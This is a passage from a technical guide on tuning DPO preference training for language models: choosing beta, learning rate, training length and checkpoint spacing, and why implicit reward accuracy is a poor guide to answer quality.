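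*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how the best beta depends on the data by changing only the rejected answers. The starting point was Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 dialogues, in which a person had chosen between two answers from an assistant. The two answers are often similar in quality, so the paper calls this the "low gap" dataset. The "high gap" dataset keeps each preferred answer but replaces the rejected one with an answer from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A third dataset mixes the two in equal parts.

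The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on each dataset at several betas for one epoch. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

Low betas did better on the low-gap pairs. In one example, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, raising beta tended to improve the win rate, and the mixed dataset showed no simple pattern. The nine-point fall is about two standard errors if each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so it is some evidence of a real effect. The reversal between low-gap and high-gap pairs is stronger evidence that the best beta depends on the data.

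Wu and colleagues explain the reversal by how much the model can learn from each pair. It can learn a fine distinction from two similar answers, and a low beta allows the larger changes needed to learn it. When the rejected answer is obviously bad, the model learns little from the pair and overfits if it keeps training on the easy contrast. The gradient analysis provides a mechanism for this, since a higher beta reduces a pair's weight sooner once the model has learned to prefer the chosen answer.

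The result has another possible explanation, because the high-gap dataset changed the source of the rejected answers as well as their quality. Every rejected answer came from a Pythia model, while the preferred ones came from Anthropic's assistant. A model could therefore widen the margins by learning to recognise Pythia's style. The models in training were also Pythia models, so lowering the probability of the rejected answers also lowered the probability of text much like their own. A low beta could do more damage under those conditions even if the quality gap were small.

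Both explanations lead to similar practical advice. The search should include betas above 0.1 when each pair compares a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and betas below 0.1 when both answers come from the same model and differ subtly.

### A rule that adapts beta to each batch

Real datasets contain both kinds of pair, so Wu and colleagues proposed changing beta during training. Their rule is

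$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar m - m_0)\big].$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the base value, usually 0.1, and $\bar m$ is the average reward margin of the pairs in the current batch, calculated with $\beta_0$. The threshold $m_0$ is a moving average of that margin over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly beta responds. The wider a batch's average margin, the higher its beta.

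If $\beta_0$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the moving average is 1.0, a batch with an average margin of 1.5 gets a beta of 0.13, and a batch with an average margin of 0.5 gets a beta of 0.07.

The method also filters each batch, by default keeping 80% of the pairs and favouring those with margins near the moving average. A very wide margin suggests that the model has little left to learn from a pair, while a strongly negative margin may mean the pair is mislabelled.

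Wu and colleagues also tried setting a separate beta for every pair, but this did worse. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose individual margins have a standard deviation of 2. With the values above, a pair's beta would typically vary by 120% of its base value. The printed formula has no floor, so it would give about a fifth of pairs a negative beta, which reverses the direction of training. Averaging over 64 randomly chosen pairs cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, and beta then varies by only about 15%. Batches of well-shuffled data have similar average margins, which keeps the batch rule stable but also limits how much it can adjust beta.

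The measured gains fit that calculation. This table gives win rates on Anthropic's dialogues.

| Method | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| DPO with adaptive beta | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive beta and filtering | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

Adapting beta without filtering added about one point or less for the two smaller models and 3.7 points for the largest. Filtering accounted for much of the remaining gain. The full method also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model as judge, from 21.0% to 23.6% for a Mistral model and from 40.4% to 43.4% for a Llama 3 model.

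In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the share of high-gap pairs, which mattered more than the rule for setting beta. Ordinary DPO won 48.0% of comparisons when the share was 30% and 29.2% when it was 40%. At 40%, the batch rule raised the win rate from 29.2% to 34.9%, recovering less than a third of the loss, while setting beta separately for each pair lowered the win rate to 16.8%. Removing poor pairs may therefore help more than a better schedule for beta.

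The rule also has four settings to tune: $\beta_0$ (which sets the scale for every batch), the share of pairs to keep, the speed of the moving average, and $\alpha$. Performance usually peaked with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.0. The best filtering ratio was 0.3 for the 2.8B model and 0.5 for the 410M model, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that small models need stricter filtering.

Win rates ranged from 53.2% to 56.8%, with no steady trend, when fixed thresholds from 0 to 10 replaced the moving average, which had reached 57.1%. This variation, some of which is probably noise, is as large as the gain from adapting beta alone.

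The default settings use a beta of 0.1 for ordinary DPO. On the low-gap data, where lower betas did better, a well-chosen fixed value might have narrowed the difference between ordinary DPO and the adaptive rule. A practitioner should search over fixed betas first and treat the adaptive rule as a later refinement.

### How the amount of data limits useful movement

Lowering beta seems natural when more comparisons are available, because a model trained on more data can move further from the reference model before it overoptimises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) gives a theoretical estimate of how much further.

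The theory assumes a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. The data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompts. The starting model selects answers independently of their rewards, so its answers are average. Training may use the comparisons in any way, provided that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is at most $K$ nats on average.

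Under these assumptions, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate limits.

- **Divergence.** Picking the best of $N$ answers costs roughly $\log N$ nats, and the best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. No policy can use $K$ nats much better than that, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
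- **Data.** A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and about $2pM$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew exactly which of these was best could gain only about as much as the maximum of $2pM$ draws.

Extra divergence stops helping once $K$ reaches the second limit, so the paper recommends a budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. The table gives $\log(1+2pM)$ for three dataset sizes.

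| Comparisons | Budget if $p = 1$ | Budget if $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 9.9 nats |

Multiplying the data by ten adds at most 2.3 nats. With noisy labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, the upper bound is the same, and the guaranteed gain has the same form with a smaller constant.

These numbers are not targets for a real run. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The paper's guarantee of what is achievable also uses $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which is 6.1 nats for 100,000 comparisons at $p = 1$, half the upper figure. In a DPO run, some of the KL divergence comes from changes in style and wording that don't improve quality, so the best checkpoint could be at a much higher KL divergence than the theory gives.

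The theory also does not predict the fall in quality that makes overoptimisation harmful. Its proxy is the exact average of the true reward given the data, so maximising it with a larger budget can never lower the expected true reward. Beyond the limit, the gain levels off. Quality declines in real experiments because the proxies are wrong in ways that the theory's construction excludes.

The paper's experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a language model on the reward. They measured how the height of the peak varies with the number of comparisons. The results support the logarithmic form but do not directly test where the peak lies. The paper lists policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

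#### From a divergence budget to a beta

The result concerns KL divergence, so applying it to beta takes another assumption. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's own answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The ideal model under a penalty of beta then has an average reward $s^2/\beta$ higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Setting that equal to a budget $K$ gives

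$$\beta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2K}}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the budget from 5.3 to 9.9 nats and lowers beta by 27%. With $p = 1$, the same increase lowers beta by 17%. A hundredfold increase in data therefore changes beta by less than the step between neighbouring values in most searches.

The spread $s$ matters far more, because the beta needed for a given KL divergence is proportional to it. If the labels imply reward differences twice as large, beta has to double. This could explain why Wu and colleagues found that higher betas worked better on high-gap data. It may also explain why the reference model matters. A model whose answers range from excellent to useless has a large $s$, while one whose answers are consistently decent has a small $s$ and needs a lower beta to reach the same KL divergence. The formula describes the ideal solution, which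 a short training run may never reach, so it is better for judging which changes matter than for calculating beta.

Hugging Face found that SmolLM3's performance stayed stable with anywhere from 2,000 to 340,000 preference pairs, except that scores with extended reasoning dropped somewhat above 100,000. More pairs per epoch also mean more training steps, so the extra steps may have caused that drop. These results suggest that practitioners can search for beta on a subset of the pairs, which takes much less compute. The final run should still take about as many steps as the runs in the search, or the chosen beta may not carry over.

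### Beta for length-normalised DPO

Some training code divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens before applying beta. The aim is to stop long answers from dominating the loss. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_w}{L_w} - \frac{h_l}{L_l}\right]\right),$$

where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Beta now multiplies nats per token instead of nats per answer, so its numerical value is on a different scale.

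If a preferred answer has 300 tokens and a log-ratio of +6 nats, its implicit reward in standard DPO with a beta of 0.1 is 0.6. Length normalisation reduces the log-ratio to 0.02 nats per token, so the same beta gives an implicit reward of 0.002. A beta of 30 would bring it back to 0.6.

Now suppose the rejected answer also has 300 tokens and a log-ratio of −9 nats. The table compares the pair's loss under several settings.

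| Loss | Beta | Reward margin | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Length-normalised | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Length-normalised | 30 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

When the chosen and rejected answers have the same length, dividing the length-normalised beta by that length gives the equivalent standard beta. A length-normalised beta of 5 is equivalent to a standard beta of 0.05 for 100-token answers, 0.017 for 300-token answers and 0.005 for 1,000-token answers. For most chat answers, a setting of 5 is therefore more permissive than the usual standard default of 0.1, even though the number is fifty times as large.

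Copying a beta between the standard and length-normalised losses can go wrong without an obvious error. On 300-token answers, a length-normalised run with a beta of 0.1 would behave like a standard run with a beta of 0.0003. Because Adam rescales the tiny gradients, the model would still learn at close to the usual speed, but beta would do little to keep it near the reference model. Conversely, a standard run with a beta of 5 reaches a margin of 1 after a gap of only 0.2 nats, so the weight of correctly ordered pairs shrinks almost immediately.

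No single factor converts length-normalised betas to standard ones when the preferred and rejected answers differ in length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and both have become 12 nats less likely. The standard margin is zero. The length-normalised values are −0.04 and −0.08 nats per token, so the normalised margin is positive and the pair counts as correctly ordered. A search over length-normalised betas therefore uses a slightly different objective, and its best result may not match any standard beta.

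Length also affects standard DPO. In long answers, small changes at each token can add up to a wide log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so a given beta starts to reduce the pair's weight earlier. This is another reason to repeat the search for beta when moving from short summaries to long reasoning.

### A starting grid and how to widen it

Each beta in a search should be a constant multiple of the one before it. In the ideal solution above, KL divergence is proportional to $1/\beta^2$. Raising beta from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the divergence by about a fifth, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 divides the divergence by 100. Equal steps such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 therefore put too many runs at the high end and too few at the low end.

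The two curves that fitted the Rafailov sweep can indicate how closely to space the beta values. Suppose the best beta lies at the worst point between two neighbouring values, and the square root of the KL divergence varies as $1/\beta$. The better of the two neighbours then keeps the following share of the maximum gain.

| Factor between betas | Share kept, logarithmic curve | Share kept, quadratic curve |
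|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 89% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% |
| 10 | 54% | 33% |

A factor of ten between beta values is too coarse. A factor of two is safe but takes seven or eight runs to cover the range from 0.003 to 0.3. A factor of about three is a reasonable compromise, particularly because the table overstates the loss for most runs. In practice, KL divergence often responds less strongly to beta than the ideal formula implies, and saved checkpoints provide models at intermediate distances from the reference model.

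For standard DPO, a defensible starting grid is 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The common default is 0.1, while 0.01 worked in some of Hugging Face's configurations and 0.3 suits data with large quality gaps. The grid also covers most of the range Hugging Face suggests exploring, which is 0.01 to 0.5. If only three runs are possible, it makes sense to drop 0.3 when the answers in each pair differ subtly, or 0.01 when they come from a strong and a weak model. For length-normalised DPO with answers of about 300 tokens, the equivalent grid is roughly 3, 10, 30 and 100.

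All runs should use the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. If one of these changes along with beta, it is impossible to know which change affected the results.

If the best result is at either end of the range of betas tested, the search should continue in that direction by the same factor until performance falls. For example, if the win rates are 61%, 57%, 53% and 51% at betas of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the next run should use 0.003. If that run reaches only 56%, the best beta is near 0.01. A run at 0.005 or 0.02 is then worthwhile only if the judge can detect differences of a few points.

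Before trying betas below those in the grid, it helps to check the reward margins at the end of the lowest-beta run. If the typical margin is only about 0.2, beta is hardly limiting the run, and a higher learning rate or more steps would have more effect than a lower beta.

If a beta of 0.3 gives the best result, the next runs to try are one with a beta of 1 and one that keeps 0.3 but uses a third of the learning rate. If the lower learning rate improves the result, the original steps were too large, and the whole grid is worth rerunning at that rate. If neither run beats the starting model, the preference pairs need checking, because changing beta can't correct reversed labels.

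When several neighbouring betas score about the same, as they did for SmolLM3's direct answers, the grid needs no refinement and the candidate with the lowest KL divergence is the natural choice.

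## How long to train

Each update can move the model further from its reference, so stopping a run early limits KL divergence, much as raising beta does. Searching over training length also takes less compute, because one run produces a series of checkpoints while each new beta needs its own run. But the two controls are not interchangeable, and the best stopping point depends heavily on the learning rate and its schedule.

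### Two routes to the same KL divergence

Suppose two runs both end 15 nats from the reference model. One uses a beta of 0.01 and stops a quarter of the way through an epoch, while the other uses 0.1 and finishes the epoch. With the 92,000 pairs used in the 2024 sweep, the first run would have seen about 23,000 pairs and the second all of them.

The runs also weight their pairs differently. At a beta of 0.1, a pair that the model still orders wrongly, with a gap of −5 nats, has about five times the weight of a pair that it orders correctly with a gap of 20 nats. At 0.01, it has only 14% more weight. Much of the later training at 0.1 therefore goes to pairs the model still gets wrong. That helps if those pairs are difficult but correctly labelled, and does harm if their labels are wrong, so neither approach is better in general.

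Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate rose and then fell with KL divergence from the reference model, in a similar way for mid-epoch checkpoints and finished models. KL divergence therefore seems to explain much of the difference in quality, whether it was controlled by beta or by stopping early. But their win rates were too noisy to rule out a modest advantage for one method. A practitioner can check by comparing answers to the same prompts from a low-beta checkpoint and a finished high-beta model with similar KL divergences.

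### The early peak in the 2024 sweep

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rate and KL divergence against the fraction of the epoch completed. With loose constraints, most of the 6.9B runs had their best win rate within the first 25% of the epoch. Their win rates then fell while KL divergence kept rising. The 1B and 2.8B models behaved similarly. (The main text links the early peak to "wider KL budgets", but the caption for the smaller models links the decline to "a low KL budget". The main text fits the other results better.)

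The 25% figure combines DPO, IPO and SLiC, so it doesn't show how often DPO alone peaked that early. It is also approximate, because each run had only four evenly spaced checkpoints before the final one. If the first checkpoint had the highest win rate, the true peak could have come at any point before the second, which was almost halfway through the epoch.

The sweep's learning rate rose steadily to its full value of 0.0000005 over a 150-step warm-up. A run that peaked a quarter of the way through the 719-step epoch, at about step 180, had therefore spent only about 30 steps at the full rate.

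The sum of the learning rate over all steps so far roughly measures how far the weights could have moved, since RMSProp and Adam largely even out the size of the gradients. The rate averages half its peak during the 150 warm-up steps, so they count as 75 full-rate steps, and the first 180 steps count as 105. The paper mentions no decay after warm-up. If the rate stays constant, the whole epoch counts as 644 full-rate steps, so the first quarter of the epoch accounts for only 16% of that total.

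If a run always peaked at the same learning rate summed over its steps, changing the schedule would change the step at which it peaked. The table shows when a 719-step run would reach the same sum as 105 steps at a rate of 0.0000005.

| Peak learning rate | Schedule | Step reached | Share of epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 150-step warm-up, then constant | 180 | 25% |
| 0.0000005 | Constant from the start | 105 | 15% |
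| 0.0000005 | 10% warm-up, then straight-line decay to zero | 145 | 20% |
| 0.00000025 | 150-step warm-up, then constant | 285 | 40% |
| 0.0000001 | 150-step warm-up, then constant | 600 | 83% |

Real runs won't follow this table exactly, because successive updates can cancel out and the data matter too, but it shows that a fivefold change in learning rate could move the same peak from early in the epoch to near its end. The sweep is good evidence that loosely constrained runs can peak early, but not that 25% of an epoch is the right place to stop.

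### Recipes that train for a whole epoch or more

Published recipes often train for a full epoch or longer. This seems to conflict with the sweep, but much of the discrepancy comes from differences in learning rate. The length of a recipe's training also does not show that its last checkpoint was its best.

Hugging Face concluded from Zephyr, an early open chat model trained with DPO, that preference training works best at about a tenth of the SFT learning rate. It tested this on SmolLM3, which had an SFT rate of 0.00002, by scanning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.00001. Rates around a tenth of the SFT rate improved the model both with and without extended reasoning, while higher rates harmed extended reasoning. Scores without extended reasoning were highest at 0.000005, but mostly because of a single coding benchmark, so the team chose 0.000001, a twentieth of the SFT rate. Hugging Face recommends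 scanning from a fifth to a twentieth of the SFT rate.

The final SmolLM3 run used 169,000 preference pairs. The drop in extended reasoning performance above 100,000 pairs was smaller than the changes caused by the learning rate, so a practitioner with a similar recipe and few runs available should tune the learning rate before the amount of data. To compare loss functions, Hugging Face trained for one epoch on instruction-following data from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the research institute Ai2.

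The number of epochs that worked for SFT is a poor starting point for DPO. SmolLM3 scored a few points higher on average after five epochs of SFT than after one, and its score on one coding benchmark with extended reasoning nearly doubled. But SFT trains the model towards fixed example answers, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers widens.

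In an older experiment, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024, *Insights into Alignment*) trained Zephyr's SFT model on subsets of UltraFeedback, which has about 63,000 pairs. DPO and three other methods all did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, at most about a sixth of the data. The researchers suggest that SFT had already taught the model much of what it needed. They scored the models on MT-Bench, which has only 160 questions, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Smaller subsets also contain fewer distinct prompts, so the result does not isolate the effect of training length.

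#### A full epoch at different learning rates

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, they trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6B to 14B, and three Llama models on about 260,000 pairs from the preference data for Olmo 3, a more recent Ai2 model. Each run lasted one epoch, with the learning rate rising over the first 10% of steps and then falling linearly. They tested each Qwen3 size at several learning rates and betas, using four chat benchmarks scored by a judge and seven benchmarks with fixed answers.

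On the combined chat benchmarks, the best learning rate was 4e-7 for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. This was the lowest rate tested at 4B and 8B, so an even lower one might have done better. On the fixed-answer benchmarks, the best rates at the same sizes were higher, from 2e-6 to 4e-6. The best 4B run scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which implies an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison between them. The worst runs finished below the SFT model. Whether a full epoch helps or harms can therefore depend on the learning rate.

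Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the settings on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate over all eleven benchmarks was 0.000001 on the Olmo 3 data and 0.000004 on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference to the dataset. But the UltraFeedback runs were also less than a quarter as long as the Olmo 3 runs, and the best setting's learning rate summed over all training steps was about 0.001 in both cases.

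Training length may therefore explain part of the difference. The evidence is weak, because the best beta changed too and 0.000004 was the highest rate in that grid. The two smallest models also did best at the same rate on both datasets, which would be unexpected if training length were the explanation. Still, anyone who changes the number of steps substantially should retest the learning rate.

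#### More than one epoch

Some recent work trains for more than one epoch. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) trained for two epochs in batches of 32, with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a method for selecting safety data, picks 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000 and trains on them for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.000005.

| Training set-up | Pairs | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Peak learning rate |
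|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 92,000 | 128 | 1 | 719 | 0.0000005 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, Olmo 3 data | 260,000 | 128 | 1 | 2,031 | 0.00000008 to 0.000008 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 128 | 1 | 469 | 0.000001 to 0.000004 |
| *DOG-DPO* | 30,000 | 64 | 3 | 1,408 | 0.000005 |

Training length depends on the number of pairs and the batch size as well as the number of epochs. For example, the three-epoch run in the table has fewer steps than the one-epoch run on Olmo 3's data. Repeating data also differs from adding new pairs, because by the second epoch the model has already widened the gaps on the pairs it sees. Barla and colleagues found that DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell.

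With any of these recipes, an earlier checkpoint could still be better than the final one. Developers who tune the learning rate by testing finished models will tend to choose a rate that suits the full run. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated checkpoints throughout training, but they studied how well early results predicted the final ranking of settings, not whether quality peaked partway through.

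### What learning-rate decay does to a mid-run checkpoint

When the learning rate stays constant after warm-up, stopping a longer run at step 180 gives the same model as a run planned for 180 steps, provided the warm-up, data order and random seed are the same. The models differ if the learning rate decays, because the planned length then determines the rate at every step after warm-up.

In the 2,031-step schedule, the learning rate at step 600 is still 78% of its peak, and the learning rates up to that point add up to the equivalent of 455 steps at the peak rate. A separate 600-step run with a 10% warm-up and full decay would end with a learning rate of zero and a total equivalent to 300 peak-rate steps, so it would probably finish closer to the reference model than the step-600 checkpoint from the longer run.

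A mid-run checkpoint may also do worse than a shorter run that completes its learning rate decay on the same pairs. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction for the next update, so the weights keep shifting from batch to batch while the learning rate is high. Smaller updates late in a run average out more of this noise.

If the learning rate decays during training, a rise in win rate near the end may be partly due to the decay, and extending the run at a high rate might not continue the gain. A clear fall after a mid-run peak is stronger evidence of overoptimisation, because the model got worse even as its updates became smaller.

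#### How to test a shorter run

Neither Rafailov and colleagues nor Mahadik and colleagues compared a mid-run checkpoint with a shorter run whose learning rate decays fully, so practitioners have to test this themselves. For example, if step 600 looks best in a 2,031-step run with batches of 128, the table lists four candidates to compare, all with the same peak learning rate.

| Candidate | Extra training steps | Pairs seen | Final learning rate | Learning-rate total, in full-rate steps |
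|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checkpoint at step 600 | 0 | 76,800 | 78% of peak | 455 |
| Branch from step 400, decaying to zero at step 600 | 200 | 76,800 | 0 | 377 |
| New 600-step run with full decay | 600 | 76,800 | 0 | 300 |
| New 910-step run with full decay | 910 | 116,500 | 0 | 455 |

The branch is the best option to try first. It resumes from an earlier checkpoint and lowers the learning rate to zero over the next 200 steps, using a third of the compute of a new 600-step run. It requires the saved optimiser state as well as the model's weights, because restarting Adam without its running averages would change the first updates. If the branch doesn't beat the existing checkpoint, there is little reason to do the longer runs.

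If the branch wins, comparing the new runs can help show why. The 600-step run uses the same amount of data as the original checkpoint, but its learning rate summed over all steps is lower. The 910-step run has the same sum as the checkpoint but trains on about 50% more pairs. If both runs beat the checkpoint, completing the learning-rate decay probably matters. If only the 600-step run does, the checkpoint had probably moved too far from the reference model, and measuring the KL divergence between them would help confirm that.

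All four candidates should use the same beta and, as far as possible, the same data order, and the judge should compare them on the same held-out prompts. If the difference between candidates is small, it is worth repeating the runs with a second training seed. Mahadik and colleagues used only one seed per setting, so their results do not show how much quality varies between runs that differ only in seed.

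### Dropping weak runs early

Early checkpoints can save compute by showing which runs are not worth finishing. At each Qwen3 size, Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after 600 steps, about 30% of the epoch, with the final ranking. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 if identical, −1 if reversed) was 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the best setting after 600 steps was also the best at the end.

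The rankings did not improve steadily. In the UltraFeedback runs, the correlation for the 1.7B model's chat results rose from 0.08 at step 96 to 0.72 at step 144. For the 1B Llama model, the setting that finished best did not rank first until step 1,400. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using partial runs to narrow the list of settings and do not propose a universal stopping point.

In simulated searches, two of the methods kept roughly the better half of the runs at steps 400, 800 and 1,600. Neither made a cut at step 200, because the chat rankings of the 8B and 14B models at that step matched the final rankings poorly. Warm-up lasted until about step 203, so by step 200 those models had received only about 10% of the learning rate summed over the full run. The first cut should come well after warm-up, at about 20% of the run or later.

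The goal of these searches was to find the best finished model. When a run may peak early, the search can stop training it but should keep its saved checkpoints as candidates, because one of them may beat every finished model.

### Where to save checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints are too sparse early in training and too close together at the end. Mahadik and colleagues saved one every 200 steps, or about 10% of the run. Under their schedule, the running sum of the learning rate is 10% of its final value at the first checkpoint and 29% at the second. It reaches 90% by 70% of the way through the run, so the last few checkpoints are likely to have similar KL divergences.

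It is better to save a checkpoint each time the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far has grown by a constant factor. While the policy is close to the reference model, the square root of the KL divergence should grow roughly in proportion to this sum. If so, the earlier calculation for spacing betas also applies here, and with a factor of 1.5 the best saved checkpoint achieves at least 96% of the maximum gain.

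The first row of the table is at 5% of the final total, and each later row is about 1.5 times the one before. One column uses the 719-step schedule, which has a 150-step warm-up and then a constant learning rate. The other uses the 2,031-step schedule, which has a 10% warm-up and then linear decay to zero.

| Share of final learning-rate total | Step in the 719-step run | Step in the 2,031-step run |
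|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 145 |
| 7.5% | 120 | 175 |
| 11% | 145 | 215 |
| 17% | 185 | 275 |
| 25% | 235 | 360 |
| 38% | 320 | 515 |
| 57% | 440 | 770 |
| 85% | 620 | 1,285 |
| 100% | 719 | 2,031 |

In the shorter run, five checkpoints fall within the first third of the epoch, where, judging by the sweep, a low-beta run is most likely to peak. The longer run has no checkpoint between steps 1,285 and 2,031 because only 15% of its summed learning rate remains after step 1,285. Another checkpoint at about step 1,650 would help show whether the final learning-rate decay improves the model or the model just keeps getting worse.

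Nine copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 126 GB at two bytes per parameter. Adam's running averages can need several times as much space as the weights, so it makes sense to save the optimiser state only at the two or three steps from which a new run is most likely to branch. A practitioner can measure KL divergence at every saved step but judge only a few well-separated checkpoints at first, then return to the neighbours of the best one.

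If the first checkpoint is the best, the learning rate is probably too high, and a run at a third of that rate would spread the early changes to the policy over more steps. If the last checkpoint is clearly the best and the win rate is still rising, the next run should use either a higher learning rate or more steps with a new decay schedule, but not both.

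## Implicit reward accuracy as a guide to quality

DPO training software usually logs implicit reward accuracy throughout a run. This takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes the probabilities behind it. In published comparisons, implicit reward accuracy has had little or no relation to the quality of the answers a model writes, even though it resembles a test score. It is better suited to finding faults in a run than to choosing a beta or a checkpoint.

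### How it differs from ranking accuracy

Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, meaning that training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, regardless of the reference model.

The two can disagree about the same pair. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −40, and training changes these to −52 and −47. The implicit rewards below use a beta of 0.1.

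| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log-probability | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| Trained model's log-probability | −52 | −47 | −5 |
| Log-ratio | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The margin is +0.5, so the pair counts as correct for implicit reward accuracy. But the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly. It is about 150 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, down from about 22,000 times before training. A pair can also count as incorrect when the trained model ranks it correctly, if the reference model strongly favours the preferred answer and training only partly reduces that preference.

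Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit reward accuracy, because users receive answers sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either, since a model could rank every pair correctly and still write poor text.

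Ties matter at the start of a run, when the trained and reference models are identical and every margin is zero. Code that requires a strictly positive margin will report an accuracy of 0%. The definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct pair, which gives 50%. A jump from 0% to about 50% in the first few steps may therefore reflect only how the software handles ties.

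### Why accuracy can rise while answers get worse

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. If a pair's gap grows from 1 nat to 100 nats, the pair is correct both before and after, so accuracy stays the same even though the model has changed a great deal. KL divergence can still be growing quickly while the accuracy curve is flat.

The pairs also consist of fixed answers, often written by people or other models, whereas users see what the trained model writes. In the earlier three-answer example, both outcomes had 100% accuracy, although one gave most of the probability to an answer that no labeller had compared with another.

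A pair can also count as correct when the model has not become more likely to write the preferred answer. This happens if training lowers only the rejected answer's probability, or lowers both probabilities but the rejected answer's by a larger factor.

A few tokens can decide which answer in a pair gets the higher implicit reward. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the answers in a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs to various lengths and calculated DPO's implicit reward on the shortened answers. Agreement with the labels rose as more of each answer was included, but it was already high with only the opening. A model can therefore achieve good accuracy largely from how answers begin, even though users have to read the whole answer.

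The practitioner BramVanroy (2024) described an extreme case on Hugging Face. GPT-4 Turbo had written the preferred answers, and a weaker model had written the rejected ones. After DPO with a beta of 0.01, implicit reward accuracy was 99.5%, and the loss was 0.021 on the training pairs and 0.013 on the validation pairs. Yet the model's answers often broke down after one or two tokens into an endless string of slashes and asterisks.

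One commenter suggested that the opening tokens alone were enough to tell the two sources apart, so the model could do well in training without getting anything right after them. The proposed remedy was to start each rejected answer with part of the GPT-4 answer and let the weaker model continue from there. Others suspected the low beta, too much training or a formatting error in the preferred answers. BramVanroy cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value, removed one of the two datasets and reduced the maximum length, but the fault persisted on some prompts. The thread did not establish the cause, but reading a handful of answers was enough to show that the model was unusable despite its near-perfect validation metrics.

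### Accuracy and win rate in the 2024 sweep

Rafailov and colleagues tested the relationship directly by plotting implicit reward accuracy against win rate for the models in their sweep.

Implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from differences in model size. Larger models both fitted the preference data better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. Someone tuning beta or picking a checkpoint is comparing models of one size, so even the IPO correlation would not help.

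Plots of training loss against win rate gave similar results. Because the loss contains beta, pooling runs with different betas makes that comparison less clear, a problem that accuracy doesn't have. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from a constructed case with three possible answers, where one model can have a lower DPO loss than another without having a higher win rate.

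Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, and the resulting noise would weaken any correlation. But the win rates were precise enough to show a clear hump when plotted against KL divergence, so a strong relationship with accuracy should also have been visible.

Accuracy and quality can be related at some stages of training even if they are uncorrelated across a whole sweep. The table gives hypothetical figures for five checkpoints from a run that overoptimises.

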